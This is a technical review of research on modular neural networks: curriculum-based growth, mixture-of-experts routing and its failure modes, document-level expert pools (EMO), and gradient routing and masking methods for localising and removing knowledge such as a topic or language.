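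These networks are very small and were trained on random inputs, although a task based on handwritten digits gave similar patterns of forgetting. A larger network that compresses images also provides some evidence. Giving the early layers of its encoder smaller initial weights and the last layer larger ones helped it separate the factors that varied between images, with little change in how well it reconstructed the images.

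### Growing a network one module at a time

*Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2024) combines an easy-to-hard curriculum with network growth. A recurrent network receives a random sequence of zeros and ones, one per step, and must output whether the last N digits contain an odd number of ones. For N = 4, if the last digits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is "odd". Training starts at N = 2, and N rises by one each time the network reaches 98% accuracy.

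The modular network began with one group of 5, 10, 15 or 20 neurons. For each new N, the researchers added a copy of the latest group, connected it to the input and to the group before it, and trained only the new group and its incoming links. The modules were therefore built in, and the researchers assigned each one its job. The comparison network was a single recurrent group of fixed size. It followed the same curriculum, gained a new output for each N and continued to train on the earlier ones.

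With at least 10 neurons per module, the modular network solved a new task in every pass of training, reaching N = 60 in 60 passes. The researchers stopped one run at N = 200. The non-modular networks levelled off much earlier, although the researchers had matched the number of trainable parameters at N = 30.

The wiring suits this task unusually well because the answer for N + 1 digits depends only on the current digit and the answer for the N digits before it, which the previous module computed one step earlier. Each new module can therefore do the same small computation as the last. This probably explains why the networks still performed well when Hamidi and colleagues copied the connections inside the first module to all the others and trained only the links between modules. With five neurons per module, these networks reached an N of about 15, compared with about 10 for the non-modular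 network, and with ten neurons per module they did as well as fully trained ones. When the researchers instead fixed the links and trained the inside of each module, the networks failed from N = 3 onwards.

Both networks followed the easy-to-hard curriculum, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The modular network had three advantages that the comparison does not separate: its chain of modules, its frozen earlier parts and many more neurons (435 against 91 at N = 30, with 15 neurons per module). The study did not include a complete chain trained on every N at the same time, so it does not show whether gradual growth was necessary. Damage to the links early in the chain lowers the accuracy of every later module, so the modules are not independent.

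### Seeding experts before general training

In language models, a curriculum can give each expert a small amount of specialised training before general training begins. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started with existing models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of each layer, intended as experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and added a router to choose one copy for each token (a word or piece of a word).

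The training had three stages. The first trained the four experts on 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems. Another language model had labelled each sentence with one expert, and the tokens in that sentence trained only that expert. The second stage froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. The third trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples without labels, and nothing in this stage required the experts to keep their roles.

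The experts largely kept their assigned roles. In the 1-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the router sent test questions of each kind to much the same experts throughout the third stage. Removing the logic expert caused a large drop in accuracy on mathematics, while removing the social expert raised it slightly. Removing the language expert reduced performance on almost every task. On some broader tests, several experts contributed to the same tasks. The trainer assigned the roles at the start, and mathematics still depended on the logic expert after training on about 300 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones.

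AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the seeded models with two controls trained on the same data, all mixed together. One had four copies of each layer with no assigned roles, and the other was an ordinary model without experts.

| Test and size of model | Seeded experts | Experts without seeding | No experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 1 billion | 34.7% | 30.5% | 36.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 3 billion | 57.2% | 51.6% | 58.0% |
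| General knowledge (MMLU), 1 billion | 31.2% | 27.1% | 29.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), 3 billion | 45.4% | 45.2% | 48.6% |

Seeding recovered much of the accuracy in mathematics that unseeded experts lost, but it gave no consistent advantage over having no experts. The control with unseeded experts also lacked both the labels and the stages, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A model that received the labelled examples throughout general training might have specialised just as well.

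The method's success also depended on the architecture. In a standard mixture of experts, the experts share the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and each expert has its own copy of the rest of the layer. With this design, the same curriculum worked in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but failed at 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and two much smaller models specialised only partly.

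*DivMoE* (2026) follows a similar order on a far larger scale. It trains four copies of a model on 40 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text, then combines them and trains the result on another 500 billion. To isolate the effect of the architecture, it gives all the models the same final fine-tuning when comparing them with other mixtures of experts, so the comparison does not show whether the order of training matters.

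Few studies test the stages directly. *FOCUS* (2026) trains a language model to combine vectors that represent expert personas, such as a doctor or a lawyer. The training covers single fields first and then works across fields. On a set of medical questions, accuracy was 79.0% with both stages, 76.2% without the first and 78.7% without the second. These vectors are not modules, and leaving out a stage removes training as well as changing the order. A better test would keep both stages and reverse their order.

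## Experts that divide the data between them

A mixture of experts can also divide a task without labels or a deliberate order of training. Each expert learns mainly from the examples it already handles better than the other experts do. Researchers have used this method since the early 1990s, first with two or three small networks and now inside language models with more than a hundred experts per layer.

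### "What" and "where"

An early test used a task from vision, where the brain identifies and locates objects along two separate pathways. In 1989 Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn simulated a retina of five by five cells, on which one of nine patterns appears in one of nine positions. For each of the 81 pictures, a network must identify the pattern (the "what" task) and its position (the "where" task), using nine outputs for each task.

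A single hidden layer trained on both tasks does not normally split into a separate group of units for each task. Each hidden unit starts with random links to all 18 outputs, and gradient descent changes its incoming weights by the sum of the corrections from those outputs. Both tasks therefore shape every unit from the first step, and nothing in the loss pushes its links to one task's outputs towards zero. *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) describes a fully distributed hidden layer as the usual result. The corrections from the two tasks can conflict, and Rueckl and colleagues found that networks with separate hidden units for each task learned more easily.

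That advantage depends on the loss. Bullinaria evolved populations of 200 networks, each with 18 hidden units, in which the number of units serving the "what" task, the "where" task or both could change. When the networks were trained on squared error, the shared units almost disappeared. When they were trained on cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers more heavily, evolution produced completely non-modular networks, and these learned faster than the modular ones. With 36 hidden units and squared error, the result varied from run to run. Interference between tasks therefore does not reliably produce modules.

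Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) supplied the separate parts instead. Their system has several expert networks and a gating network, which decides how much each expert contributes. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a later version. The gate computes a score sᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  y = Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ,

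where yᵢ is the output of expert i and y is the output of the whole system.

For the "what" and "where" tasks, Jacobs and Jordan used three experts with 36, 18 and no hidden units. All three received the picture and a signal that named the task, while the gate received only the signal. In every run, competition led one of the larger experts to learn "what" and the expert without hidden units to learn "where", even though one larger expert could have learned both tasks or the two larger ones could have learned one each. The expert without hidden units was suited to "where" because a single layer of weights can learn that task.

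The gate's input limited how it could divide the examples. It received only the task signal, so it could not have sent pictures on the left to one expert and pictures on the right to another. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, also found that the gate's input strongly influenced how their system divided a vowel-recognition task. But a gate can learn categories that are not given in its input. When Jacobs and Jordan trained six experts to control a robot arm, the gate received a label for each load but not the load's weight, and it learned to use different experts for light, medium and heavy loads.

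### How a small advantage grows

The division depends on how the system shares out the blame for an error. Let y* be the right output. The later version gives each expert a share of responsibility for each example:

hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−|y* − yᵢ|²/2σ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−|y* − yⱼ|²/2σ²).

An expert's responsibility is large if the gate gives it a large weight and its own error is small, and σ sets how strongly differences in error affect the responsibilities. Gradient descent then changes each of the gate's scores in proportion to hᵢ − gᵢ, and each expert's output in proportion to hᵢ(y* − yᵢ). The gate shifts weight towards the experts with smaller errors, and those experts also receive most of the correction.

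Suppose task A requires the output 1 and task B requires −1, and each of two experts can output only one number. Expert 1 starts at 0.1 and expert 2 at −0.1, the gate gives each a share of ½ on both tasks, and 2σ² is 1. On task A the squared errors are 0.81 and 1.21, so the responsibilities are 0.60 and 0.40. On task B both are reversed. Task A therefore pulls expert 1 upwards with a strength of 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54, and task B pulls it downwards with a strength of 0.40 × 1.1 = 0.44. Expert 1 moves towards 1 and, by symmetry, expert 2 moves towards −1. When their outputs are 0.2 and −0.2 and the gate's shares on task A are 0.6 and 0.4, expert 1's responsibility for task A has risen to 0.77.

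An error computed from the combined output would not separate the experts in this way. The two outputs average 0, so task A would push each expert up as much as task B pushed it down, and these pushes would cancel until the gate began to separate the tasks. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues explain that the combined error makes experts cooperate. Each expert has to correct the error the others leave, which tends to produce solutions that use many experts for every example.

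"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the competitive version on four vowels spoken by 75 people. The vowels form two pairs that are hard to tell apart, and each expert could learn only one straight boundary. At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise boundary. Small differences between them then grew until some experts separated one pair of vowels and the rest separated the other. The mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach the target error, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks of similar size. Both were 90% accurate on new speakers.

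In every run, though, the gate used only two or three of the four or eight experts. That was enough for this task, but the same feedback can leave a system with too few. In the example with two numbers, suppose expert 1 starts at 0 and expert 2 at −3. Expert 1 is closer to the right answer on both tasks, so it gets nearly all the responsibility for task A and 95% for task B. The gate shifts towards expert 1 on both tasks, so expert 2 learns little and may never become useful.

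### Collapse and poor specialisation

An idle expert is a sign of collapse, the router (or gate) failure that Sun and Guyon describe. Poor specialisation is a different failure, in which every expert is in use but each contributes to every kind of example. A router that picks experts at random produces neither collapse nor specialisation.

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, used entropy to measure whether the router chose confidently and whether it used all the modules. Entropy is 0 when a choice is certain and highest when all options are equally likely, so it should be low for the router's choice on a single example and high for its average choice over many examples. To avoid collapse, they assigned examples to modules, trained the modules and the router for many steps, and only then revised the assignments. A small language model that chose one of 15 modules for each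 word predicted text better than one with a single fixed module. On images, modules raised accuracy on the training data but not on new images, because the router overfitted to particular features.

Real data rarely come with a known correct division, so it is hard to say how far a router falls short. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore generated data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The right answer is

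y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. Other versions used sequences, in which the rule could change at every step. The researchers gave each modular network exactly R modules, so that a perfect solution would use one module per rule.

They compared four kinds of network:

- a monolithic network, which receives the numbers and the label and has no separate modules;
- a modular network, in which each module also computes how much it should contribute, using the numbers and the label;
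- a modular network whose router sees only the label, so the numbers cannot distract it;
- a modular network with the correct routing built in, one module for each rule.

With p(m) as the average share of module m, their main measure of collapse is

C = R/(R − 1) × Σₘ max(0, 1/R − p(m)).

Suppose there are four rules, two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two rules and the fourth does nothing. The shares are ¼, ¼, ½ and 0, so C = 4/3 × ¼ = 0.33. A companion measure uses only the share of the least-used module and gives 1, the worst possible score. To measure specialisation, the researchers divided the mutual information between rules and modules by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1. The example scores 0.25, because knowing which module was chosen provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule. Random routing scores 0 for collapse but 1, the worst score, for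 specialisation.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks with between 2 and 32 rules. The network with correct routing did best in 61.4% of the comparisons, followed by the one whose router saw only the label (20.5%), the monolithic network (10.8%) and the ordinary modular network (7.3%). In a direct comparison, the ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one 59.6% of the time, but usually by a small margin. Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew, and correct routing helped most when there were many rules. Hiding the numbers from the router improved specialisation only slightly.

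The learned routers could have represented the correct routing, and one of them received only the label, which was all the information it needed. The problem was therefore in their training. A shortage of examples cannot explain the failure, because every training step used new data. However, the networks had no extra loss term to keep all the modules in use, and Mittal and colleagues suggest adding one as a possible remedy.

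### Competition between groups of neurons

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, published in August 2026, builds the remedy into the loss and dispenses with a separate router. The method divides the neurons of an ordinary layer into groups, and the group with the strongest total activity wins the example. The others are switched off, so the classification error trains only the winner in that layer. The added loss is

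average entropy of the choice for each image − entropy of the average choice.

Kirsch and colleagues measured these two quantities. With four groups, the loss is 0 − ln 4 ≈ −1.39 when choices are confident and evenly spread. It is 0 − 0 = 0 under collapse and ln 4 − ln 4 = 0 under total indecision, so it discourages both failures equally.

The researchers trained a small image classifier on 100 classes, with four competing groups in one layer. Its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and the winning group was 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.39. In the ordinary network, the mutual information between the class and the most active group was only 0.04. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, although the added loss never used the class labels.

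A learned router did about as well as direct competition with four groups, but with 16 its accuracy fell to 51.0%, against 56.8% for direct competition, and its choices revealed less about the class. This fits Mittal and colleagues' finding that learned routing gets worse as the number of modules rises.

The ablation results are less clear. The researchers matched each class to the group that won it most often, then deleted one group at a time. In the second of the three hidden layers after the convolutional part, deleting a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on its own classes and 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.6, so competition barely changed the gap in this layer. In the third layer, the gap was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 without it. So informative routing is not enough to show that a group has become important to its classes.

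Switching off the losing groups during training also mattered. When the researchers used the added loss but kept all the groups active, the winning group still revealed much about the class. But it did not work reliably alone, because the other groups had always contributed during training.

### Experts inside language models

In a modern language model, the part of each layer that follows the attention mechanism is a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller ones. For a token whose current representation is the list of numbers x, the router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score per expert and converts the scores into probabilities p. It then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities:

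output = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. A model can then have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. Some designs add shared experts, which process every token.

The usual protection against collapse is a load-balancing loss,

L_LB = n Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, an even split gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with certainty, the loss is 4. The slope with respect to Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so gradient descent lowers the probabilities of busy experts most strongly.

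Load balancing keeps the experts in use but does not determine how they divide the work. They often divide it by type of word rather than by subjects such as medicine and law. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that the router assigns a token to experts mainly according to which token it is, even when the surrounding sentences differ widely. Kirsch and colleagues' small model had already developed modules for numerals, for the beginnings of sentences and for the word "the". *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that, under ordinary training, tokens with similar linguistic functions take similar routes through the layers.

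Part of the reason may be how developers compute the balance. To limit communication between processors, they usually compute it separately for small batches of only a few documents. If a batch consists mostly of medical articles, sending them all to one medical expert incurs a large penalty. Dividing the data by type of word avoids the penalty because nearly every document contains names, prepositions and punctuation.

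Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that because the router is a linear map, tokens use similar experts exactly when their representations are similar. They also prove that load balancing suppresses the directions that representations share. If a batch comes from a few documents on one subject, that subject could be one of those directions. They found the experts' roles hard to interpret, and in deeper layers unrelated texts used almost the same experts.

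Topic does have some effect. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the most important neurons inside the experts for texts from different fields. In the open model OLMoE, 24% of these neurons were the same across fields. When the comparison included only tokens that occurred in all the texts, the figure rose to 48%, so vocabulary explains much of the difference. But the most important neurons for the same word still differed between fields. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrow operations that are neither purely grammatical nor as broad as a subject. For example, one OLMoE expert responds to the "amine" in "glutamine" and helps the model complete rare chemical names.

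Such experts are the wrong kind of module for running or removing one field of knowledge. Processing a medical article requires the experts for names, punctuation and prepositions as well as those for chemical terms, so even a single subject uses most of the model.

### Fixing the domains in advance

The direct solution is to choose the experts' subjects beforehand. *DEMix Layers* (2021) gives each domain its own expert and takes the domain from a document's metadata, such as its source. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) train separate experts on predefined domains, such as mathematics or biomedicine, and then merge them into one mixture of experts. AlKhamissi and colleagues' seeded experts also began with assigned roles, but the labels covered only a small first stage of training.

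These methods produce experts that can work separately, but someone has to choose the domains and label the training data. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) object in *EMO* that the labels are often ambiguous or hard to obtain for a whole training set. An article on the economics of vaccination, for example, could belong to medicine or to economics. Fixed domains also limit what the model can learn from the data as a whole and may fit a new subject poorly.

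ModuleFormer (2023) tried to avoid the need for domains by increasing the mutual information between tokens and experts. Its developers compared it only with models that had no experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min reproduced the method, it did no better than a standard mixture of experts and performed much worse when fewer than 40% of its experts were kept. An expert for prepositions also gives high mutual information, which may be why this objective does not produce groups for whole subjects.

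### Document boundaries as the only label

EMO relies on the fact that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. The method never names the subject. It only requires all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from a common pool, in four steps:

1. The router computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document, and the d experts with the highest averages form the pool.
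3. For each token, it sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. Each token uses the k most probable experts that remain.

Take a document with three tokens and a layer with four experts, where d is 2 and k is 1:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
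| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Experts A and B form the pool. Token 3 would normally have used D, but its probabilities are now 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for A and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for B, so it uses A. The prediction error for token 3 then trains A, which gradually learns to handle this kind of document, while D receives no training from the document.

The pool size d controls how strict the constraint is. If d equals k, every token in the document uses the same experts, which leaves the model little flexibility. If d equals the total number of experts, the method becomes an ordinary mixture of experts. A model trained with one fixed pool size works badly at other sizes. In a shorter training run of 130 billion tokens with d fixed at 32, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 36.6% with 32 experts, 29.6% with 8 and 33.6% with all of them. Drawing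 d at random for each document gave 37.0%, 33.7% and 38.1% at the same three sizes. The final method therefore draws d uniformly between k and the total number of experts that the router can choose.

Load balancing also needs to change. When it is computed over a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, while the pool limits them to a few. This conflict made training unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead computed each expert's use across all the processors, so one document can use a few experts heavily as long as other documents use different ones.

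The experts are built into the architecture, but the groups they form emerge during training. The constraint makes tokens in the same document share a pool of experts. It doesn't require two medical articles to have similar pools, or a medical article and a film review to have different ones.

### Running part of the model

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Each model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, with 8 active at a time. One expert is shared, and the router chooses among the others.

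They then tested whether a few experts are enough for a single subject. For each subject in MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, they ran the model on sample questions, ranked the experts in every layer by average routing probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy with 25% of its experts and about 3 with 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. With all its experts, the standard model scores 42.4% on MMLU, and guessing would give 25%, so a loss of 15 points removes most of its margin over guessing.

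| Test | Standard model, all experts | EMO, all experts | EMO, 25% of experts | EMO, 12.5% of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | – | – |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | – | – |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The first two columns show how the constraint affects the full models. EMO scores lower than the standard model on four of the five rows, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, although Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two as matched. The shorter runs show the same pattern, with EMO ahead only on MMLU. These drops are small compared with the standard model's drops when it runs with fewer experts.

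Even with Easy-EP, a better selection method that takes more compute, the standard model's accuracy fell sharply as the number of experts shrank. EMO did well with either method, and one sample prompt with a few worked examples was enough to find a good set. In the shorter runs, EMO's sets of 32 and 8 experts also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch.

The averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of questions that fit no single subject. The small sets of experts did worse on that category than models of the same size trained from scratch. This limits their use as small general-purpose models, but it also supports the claim that EMO's knowledge is localised. If every set contained some knowledge of every subject, the small sets should have done better on mixed questions.

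The constraint works best when applied throughout training. When Wang, Bhagia and Min applied it to the standard model only for a final 50 billion tokens, MMLU accuracy with a quarter of the experts was 38.8%, compared with 41.4% for EMO. This was still well above the standard model's accuracy with so few experts, so a short final stage recovered much of the benefit.

### What EMO's experts specialise in

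To see how each model divides text, the researchers grouped the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents by their routing probabilities. The standard model's groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be", and each document's tokens were scattered among them. EMO's groups included health, news reporting, US politics, and film and music reviews, and most tokens from one document fell into the same group. Claude Code, an AI system, wrote the descriptions of the groups.

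A second comparison, which did not depend on those descriptions, used 20 million web documents that an existing data set sorts into 24 subjects. It measured how similarly each pair of subjects used the experts. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. Related subjects used the experts more similarly than unrelated ones. The separation was weak in the early layers and clearer in the later ones, much as competition between groups of neurons worked better in the later layers of the image classifier.

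EMO also has a separate group for the first token of every document, when there is no context to indicate the subject. The model usually switches to a stable set of experts by the second token. Because so little text is available by then, some of these early choices presumably reflect the style or format of the opening rather than the subject.

Separate groups of experts could make a model easier to update. In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min took out 32 experts, trained them further and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts did when run alone. The researchers also suggest switching off groups for particular uses, such as the gambling or adult content groups in a product for children, or restricting access to biomedical experts that someone could misuse.

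The tests do not yet show that removing the experts chosen for a subject would remove the model's knowledge of it. They show that those experts are enough for the subject, but not that the model needs them. Other experts may hold copies of the same knowledge, and the shared expert and the attention layers, which process every document, may hold some of it too.

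## Choosing which parameters learn from which data

With EMO, researchers have to find the experts for a subject after training. They can instead decide before training where each kind of knowledge will go, by controlling which parameters each example changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a general way to do this. Because the modules are assigned, the main test is whether the rest of the network lacks their abilities.

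### Masking the gradient

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which finds the gradient by working back from the loss through the slope at each unit's output. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass as it is, but multiplies the slopes in the backward pass by numbers that depend on the example. If unit v sends its output to several later units u, the routed slope at v is

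G(v) = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ G(u) ∂u/∂v.

The sum runs over the later units, and G is 1 at the loss. The trainer chooses the mask α. A value of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and a value of 0 blocks the gradient. A negative value reverses the gradient, so the parameters that receive it through the mask learn to do worse on that example. In practice, trainers need only one mask for each kind of example, applied in a few layers.

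Suppose a network's output is the sum of a general part and a reserved part, which both start at 0. The right output for examples of a certain kind is 1, and each step moves a part by half the error unless a mask blocks it. For the first labelled example of this kind, the forward pass uses both parts and gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the error is 1. The mask lets only the reserved part learn, so the reserved part moves to 0.5 and the general part stays at 0. For a second labelled example, the error is 0.5, and the reserved part moves to 0.75.

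The next example is of the same kind but has no label. The forward pass again uses both parts and gives 0.75. No mask applies, so the update corrects the remaining error of 0.25 by raising each part by 0.125. If the trainer now deletes the reserved part, the output falls from 1 to 0.125.

### An encoder in two halves

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder. Its encoder compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructed the image from those numbers. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained another decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone, without changing the encoder. The new decoder's average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, for which it drew almost the same picture every time.

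The split also depended on penalizing the absolute size of the 32 numbers. With the usual penalties but no routing, the error was 0.13 on both sets of digits. With routing, no penalties, and a separate main decoder for each set, the errors were 0.08 and 0.09, so the last 16 numbers still described all ten digits.

Routing alone failed because the two tasks are entangled, meaning that learning one also teaches part of the other. An encoder trained only on digits 0 to 4, with no routing or penalties, produces an encoding from which a new decoder can also reconstruct 5 to 9. The reverse also holds, with an error of 0.08 on both sets of digits when the encoder was trained only on 5 to 9. Presumably the same strokes and curves make up all the digits. Leaving examples of a capability out of the training data may therefore not stop a network from acquiring much of it.

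Cloud and colleagues also used routing to split the features of an image classifier between two groups of 50 classes. Accuracy fell considerably, which they attribute to routing rather than to the penalty.

### Deleting a topic and teaching it again

A model that does badly on a topic after a deletion may still contain the knowledge in a form that a little training restores. Researchers therefore retrain the model on examples of the topic and measure how quickly its performance recovers. They compare it with a model trained from scratch without the topic's examples, an approach called data filtering. If the first model recovers much faster than the filtered one, the deletion left some of the knowledge in place.

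Cloud and colleagues applied this test to a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 children's stories. The topic was trees, and about a fifth of the stories counted as on-topic because they contained a word such as "tree" or "forest". They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed the topic to them word by word. For "tree", they multiplied the gradient to the original neurons in those layers by −0.75. For "bird", which is common in tree stories but also occurs in others, the multiplier was about 0.27, and for "the" it was 1. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on 64 stories from outside the topic to repair the damage.

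When every tree story had a label, the filtered model best withstood retraining on 64 tree stories. RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal activity on a topic, caused the largest rise in loss at first, but retraining undid most of that rise. When some labels were missing, routing beat every alternative before and after retraining. A filtered model learns about trees from the stories the filter misses.

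Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a filtered model wrote fluently about an oak called Bob who goes shopping for thread, apparently without having learned what a tree is. A routed model wrote broken sentences about squirrels and an ice cream truck. The routed model's higher loss on tree stories therefore partly reflects general damage. After the researchers corrected for this damage, routing with complete labels withstood retraining only about as well as RMU.

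Still, routing had moved knowledge into the added neurons. When Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, deleting those neurons had almost no effect.

In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed only 20 words from one specialist field to a reserved region. Deleting that region raised the loss by 1.69 on texts from the field and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not specific to the field. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two documents from the field, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the field's texts, but only 0.03 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation only reduced the 0.18 to 0.17, so the routing had evidently localised more than those words.

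### Absorption

A region that learns from some labelled examples also takes up related learning from unlabelled ones, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they routed the word "California" to one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were among the words most closely aligned with that number, although the researchers had not routed any of them.

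In their explanation, labelled examples create useful features in the reserved region, and those features then reduce the error on related unlabelled examples by contributing to the forward pass. With less error left to correct, training does little to build the same features elsewhere. In the network with two parts, the general part moved by only 0.125 on the unlabelled example. Without the two labelled examples before it, the error would have been 1 and the general part would have moved by 0.5.

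This requires the reserved region to be active on unlabelled examples. In DEMix, each expert processes only its own domain, and unlabelled text goes to the general expert. If the two-part network worked this way, the reserved part would contribute nothing to an unlabelled example, however much it had learned. The general part would move to 0.5 on the first such example and 0.75 on the second, as it would with no labelled examples.

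A DEMix model trained on the tree stories failed in this way whenever any tree story lacked a label. Removing the tree expert then lowered the loss on tree stories, because the general expert had learned from far more text, including the unlabelled tree stories, and predicted tree stories better than the tree expert did.

Knowledge can also be stored in a removable part of a network without a gradient mask. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In every layer, 500 shared neurons were active for all articles, and each article also had its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. All the active neurons learned from the article, but the shared neurons received conflicting updates from every other article, while each neuron in the pool was active for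 only one article in 80. According to Ghosal and colleagues, an article's own selection therefore learns its unique facts first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to learn them from.

When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's selection of neurons with that of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article and kept those that other articles also contained. The result closely matched retraining without the first article. They object that strict gradient routing prevents a model from learning jointly across sources, and that giving each source a separate region becomes impractical when there are millions. Their own method has to apply the right selection of neurons whenever the model needs an article's facts.

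### Masking parameters instead of activity

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the gradients at the units' activations. If two successive weights compute h = w₁x and y = w₂h, a mask at h stops w₁ from learning and blocks the gradient that reaches earlier layers through h. But w₂ still learns from the example, because its gradient depends only on h and the error in y. Masking at the activations therefore disturbs layers that the trainer may want to train normally and fails to protect some of the weights next to the mask.

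Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead calculated all the slopes as usual and set those of the protected parameters to zero just before the update. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves some neurons and attention heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism) in every layer. It treats three kinds of example differently:

| Example | Forward pass | What learns |
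|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Whole network | Reserved parameters only |
| Labelled as general | Reserved parameters switched off | All other parameters |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All parameters |

Training on general examples with the reserved parameters switched off prepares the network to work without them.

To test the method with missing labels, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In a model with 64 million parameters, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, among the unlabelled data. After the deletion, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, compared with 100%, by definition, for filtering. The method's leakage stayed between 0.5%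 and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Among models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, leakage was lower in the larger ones.

The researchers also looked for absorption in the gradients. With all masks off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to parameter size, in the reserved parameters than English text did. The other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages. This model had trained with complete labels, so the test shows where unlabelled text would update the model once the division exists, but not how the division forms when labels are missing.

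Shilov and colleagues tested their method on Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier, including its mistakes. They trained a model with 254 million parameters and targeted biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. After the deletion, the routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and its performance on the neighbouring subjects was between theirs. Even the weak filter lowered performance on those subjects, because they overlap with biology. On general subjects, the routed model matched an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute.

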